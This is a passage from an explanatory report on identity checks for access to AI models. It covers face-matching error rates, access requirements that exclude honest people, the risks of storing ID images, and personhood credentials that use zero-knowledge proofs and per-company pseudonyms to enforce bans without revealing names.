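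A valid document may not be enough, because the software also has to match it to the user's face. Fatima and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics*, tested five commercial systems on 3,991 people. Two performed equally well across demographic groups, and two did not. One of the two equitable systems still wrongly rejected about one in ten honest people. At that rate, a company using the system without a second check would turn away about 1,000 of 10,000 harmless applicants, while a risk score with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 100.

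A rejected applicant can usually try again. This helps a lot if the problem was bad lighting, but less if the software is bad at recognising people with the applicant's skin tone, especially where support staff can't overrule it.

The programmes for security work have further requirements, and each can exclude people for reasons unrelated to danger.

| Requirement | Honest people who may not meet it | What a company could accept instead |
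| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical government ID and a matching face | Refugees, people with expired documents, people the software fails to recognise | A check in person or by video |
| Paid plan | Students, volunteers, people whose bank cards don't work abroad | Free access for vetted maintainers of important software |
| Hardware security key | People who can't afford one or can't get one delivered | A key that the company sends after approval |
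| An organisation, for the highest tiers | Freelancers, independent researchers | A client or professional body that vouches for the person |

Of these, Ines lacks only the organisation.

The organisation requirement may exclude some of the people who most need these models for defence, because volunteers maintain a lot of important software in their spare time. One of them maintained xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. In 2024 an engineer discovered that someone using the name Jia Tan had hidden a backdoor in the tools. Jia Tan had won the maintainer's trust over about two years of useful contributions.

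This case also supports identity checks. Jia Tan's long record of good conduct was part of the attack, so a conduct score would probably have rated the account as safe. Asking for a passport might have ended the attempt, or it might have done nothing, since many people suspect that a government was responsible, and a government could issue a passport for a false identity. A requirement to apply through an employer would have excluded the maintainer.

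### Stored passports and faces

People who pass an identity check also give up some privacy, because someone else now holds a copy of their documents. Persona holds the copies for Anthropic, which is the data controller, meaning it is legally responsible for how this information is used.

The face scan is the most sensitive part because people can replace a leaked password but can't easily change their face. Software turns the selfie into a template, a set of numbers that describes the geometry of the face. Anthropic added these checks to its privacy policy on 17 June, five days after the order against foreign nationals, but a spokesperson said the change was unrelated to Fable or Mythos, dev.ua reported.

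ID images that a company keeps for appeals can leak. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had breached an outside firm that handled its customer support. The attackers may have obtained photographs of government IDs from about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age.

Deleting the images after a successful check would reduce this risk. The company would need to keep only the result, the date and perhaps a scrambled form of the document number, to recognise the same passport if someone used it again. If an applicant fails the check, the company has a reason to keep the images until the appeal period ends, but much less reason to keep them afterwards.

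### Proving one fact without a name

An AI company often needs only one fact about a user. To enforce a ban, for example, it needs to know whether the person has had an account before, but not her name. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to prove such a fact without revealing a name.

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person and not an AI system. In outline, Ines would get and use one as follows:

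1. She shows her passport to an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that it has not already given her a credential.
2. Her phone creates a secret number, and the issuer adds a matching public number to a list.
3. When she opens an account, her phone proves that she holds the secret for one of the numbers on the list, without revealing which one.
4. Her phone also combines the secret with the name of the AI company to produce a pseudonym.

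The proof in the third step is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The pseudonym in the fourth step makes bans possible. Ines might always be "7F3A" at OpenAI and "91C0" at Anthropic. If OpenAI bans her and she opens another account, her phone produces 7F3A again and OpenAI recognises it. But OpenAI and Anthropic can't tell that 7F3A and 91C0 are the same person, even if they compare their records, and neither can the issuer.

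Such a credential could have linked the Tumbler Ridge attacker's two accounts without revealing her name. It would also make large distillation campaigns harder, because an operator with 25,000 accounts would need credentials from 25,000 people.

A banned user might be able to buy access to other people's credentials. Some people would rent theirs out for a few dollars, as some now rent out bank accounts to money launderers. The limit of one credential per person also holds only within a single issuer, so if a country has three issuers that don't compare their lists, a banned user can come back twice. Someone who loses her phone needs a new secret, which produces a new pseudonym, so the issuer also has to stop people from falsely reporting a lost phone every time a company bans them.

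The privacy also weakens enforcement. If 7F3A plans a murder, OpenAI can ban the account but can't give the police a name, so this kind of credential loses much of KYC's deterrent effect. A company could require ordinary identification for a model that writes working exploits and accept a credential for its other models. Companies would also have no common name to use when warning each other about a dangerous person, though this would protect someone like Ines from having a mistaken flag follow her between services.

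The issuer still has to examine a document at the start, so it may also reject a refugee whom Persona would reject. Adler and colleagues recognise the danger of giving issuers too much power, and recommend letting people choose among several. Rejection by one issuer is then less serious, but the limit on how many credentials a person can have is weaker.

The same technique can also prove that Ines is over 18, lives in a supported country or holds a professional certificate. The man in New Zealand could have proved where he lived without showing a Russian passport. The technique could prove nationality too. If every user had carried such a credential in June, Anthropic could have obeyed the government's order within hours by blocking only foreigners, and the Americans who lost Fable for 19 days would have had less reason to complain.
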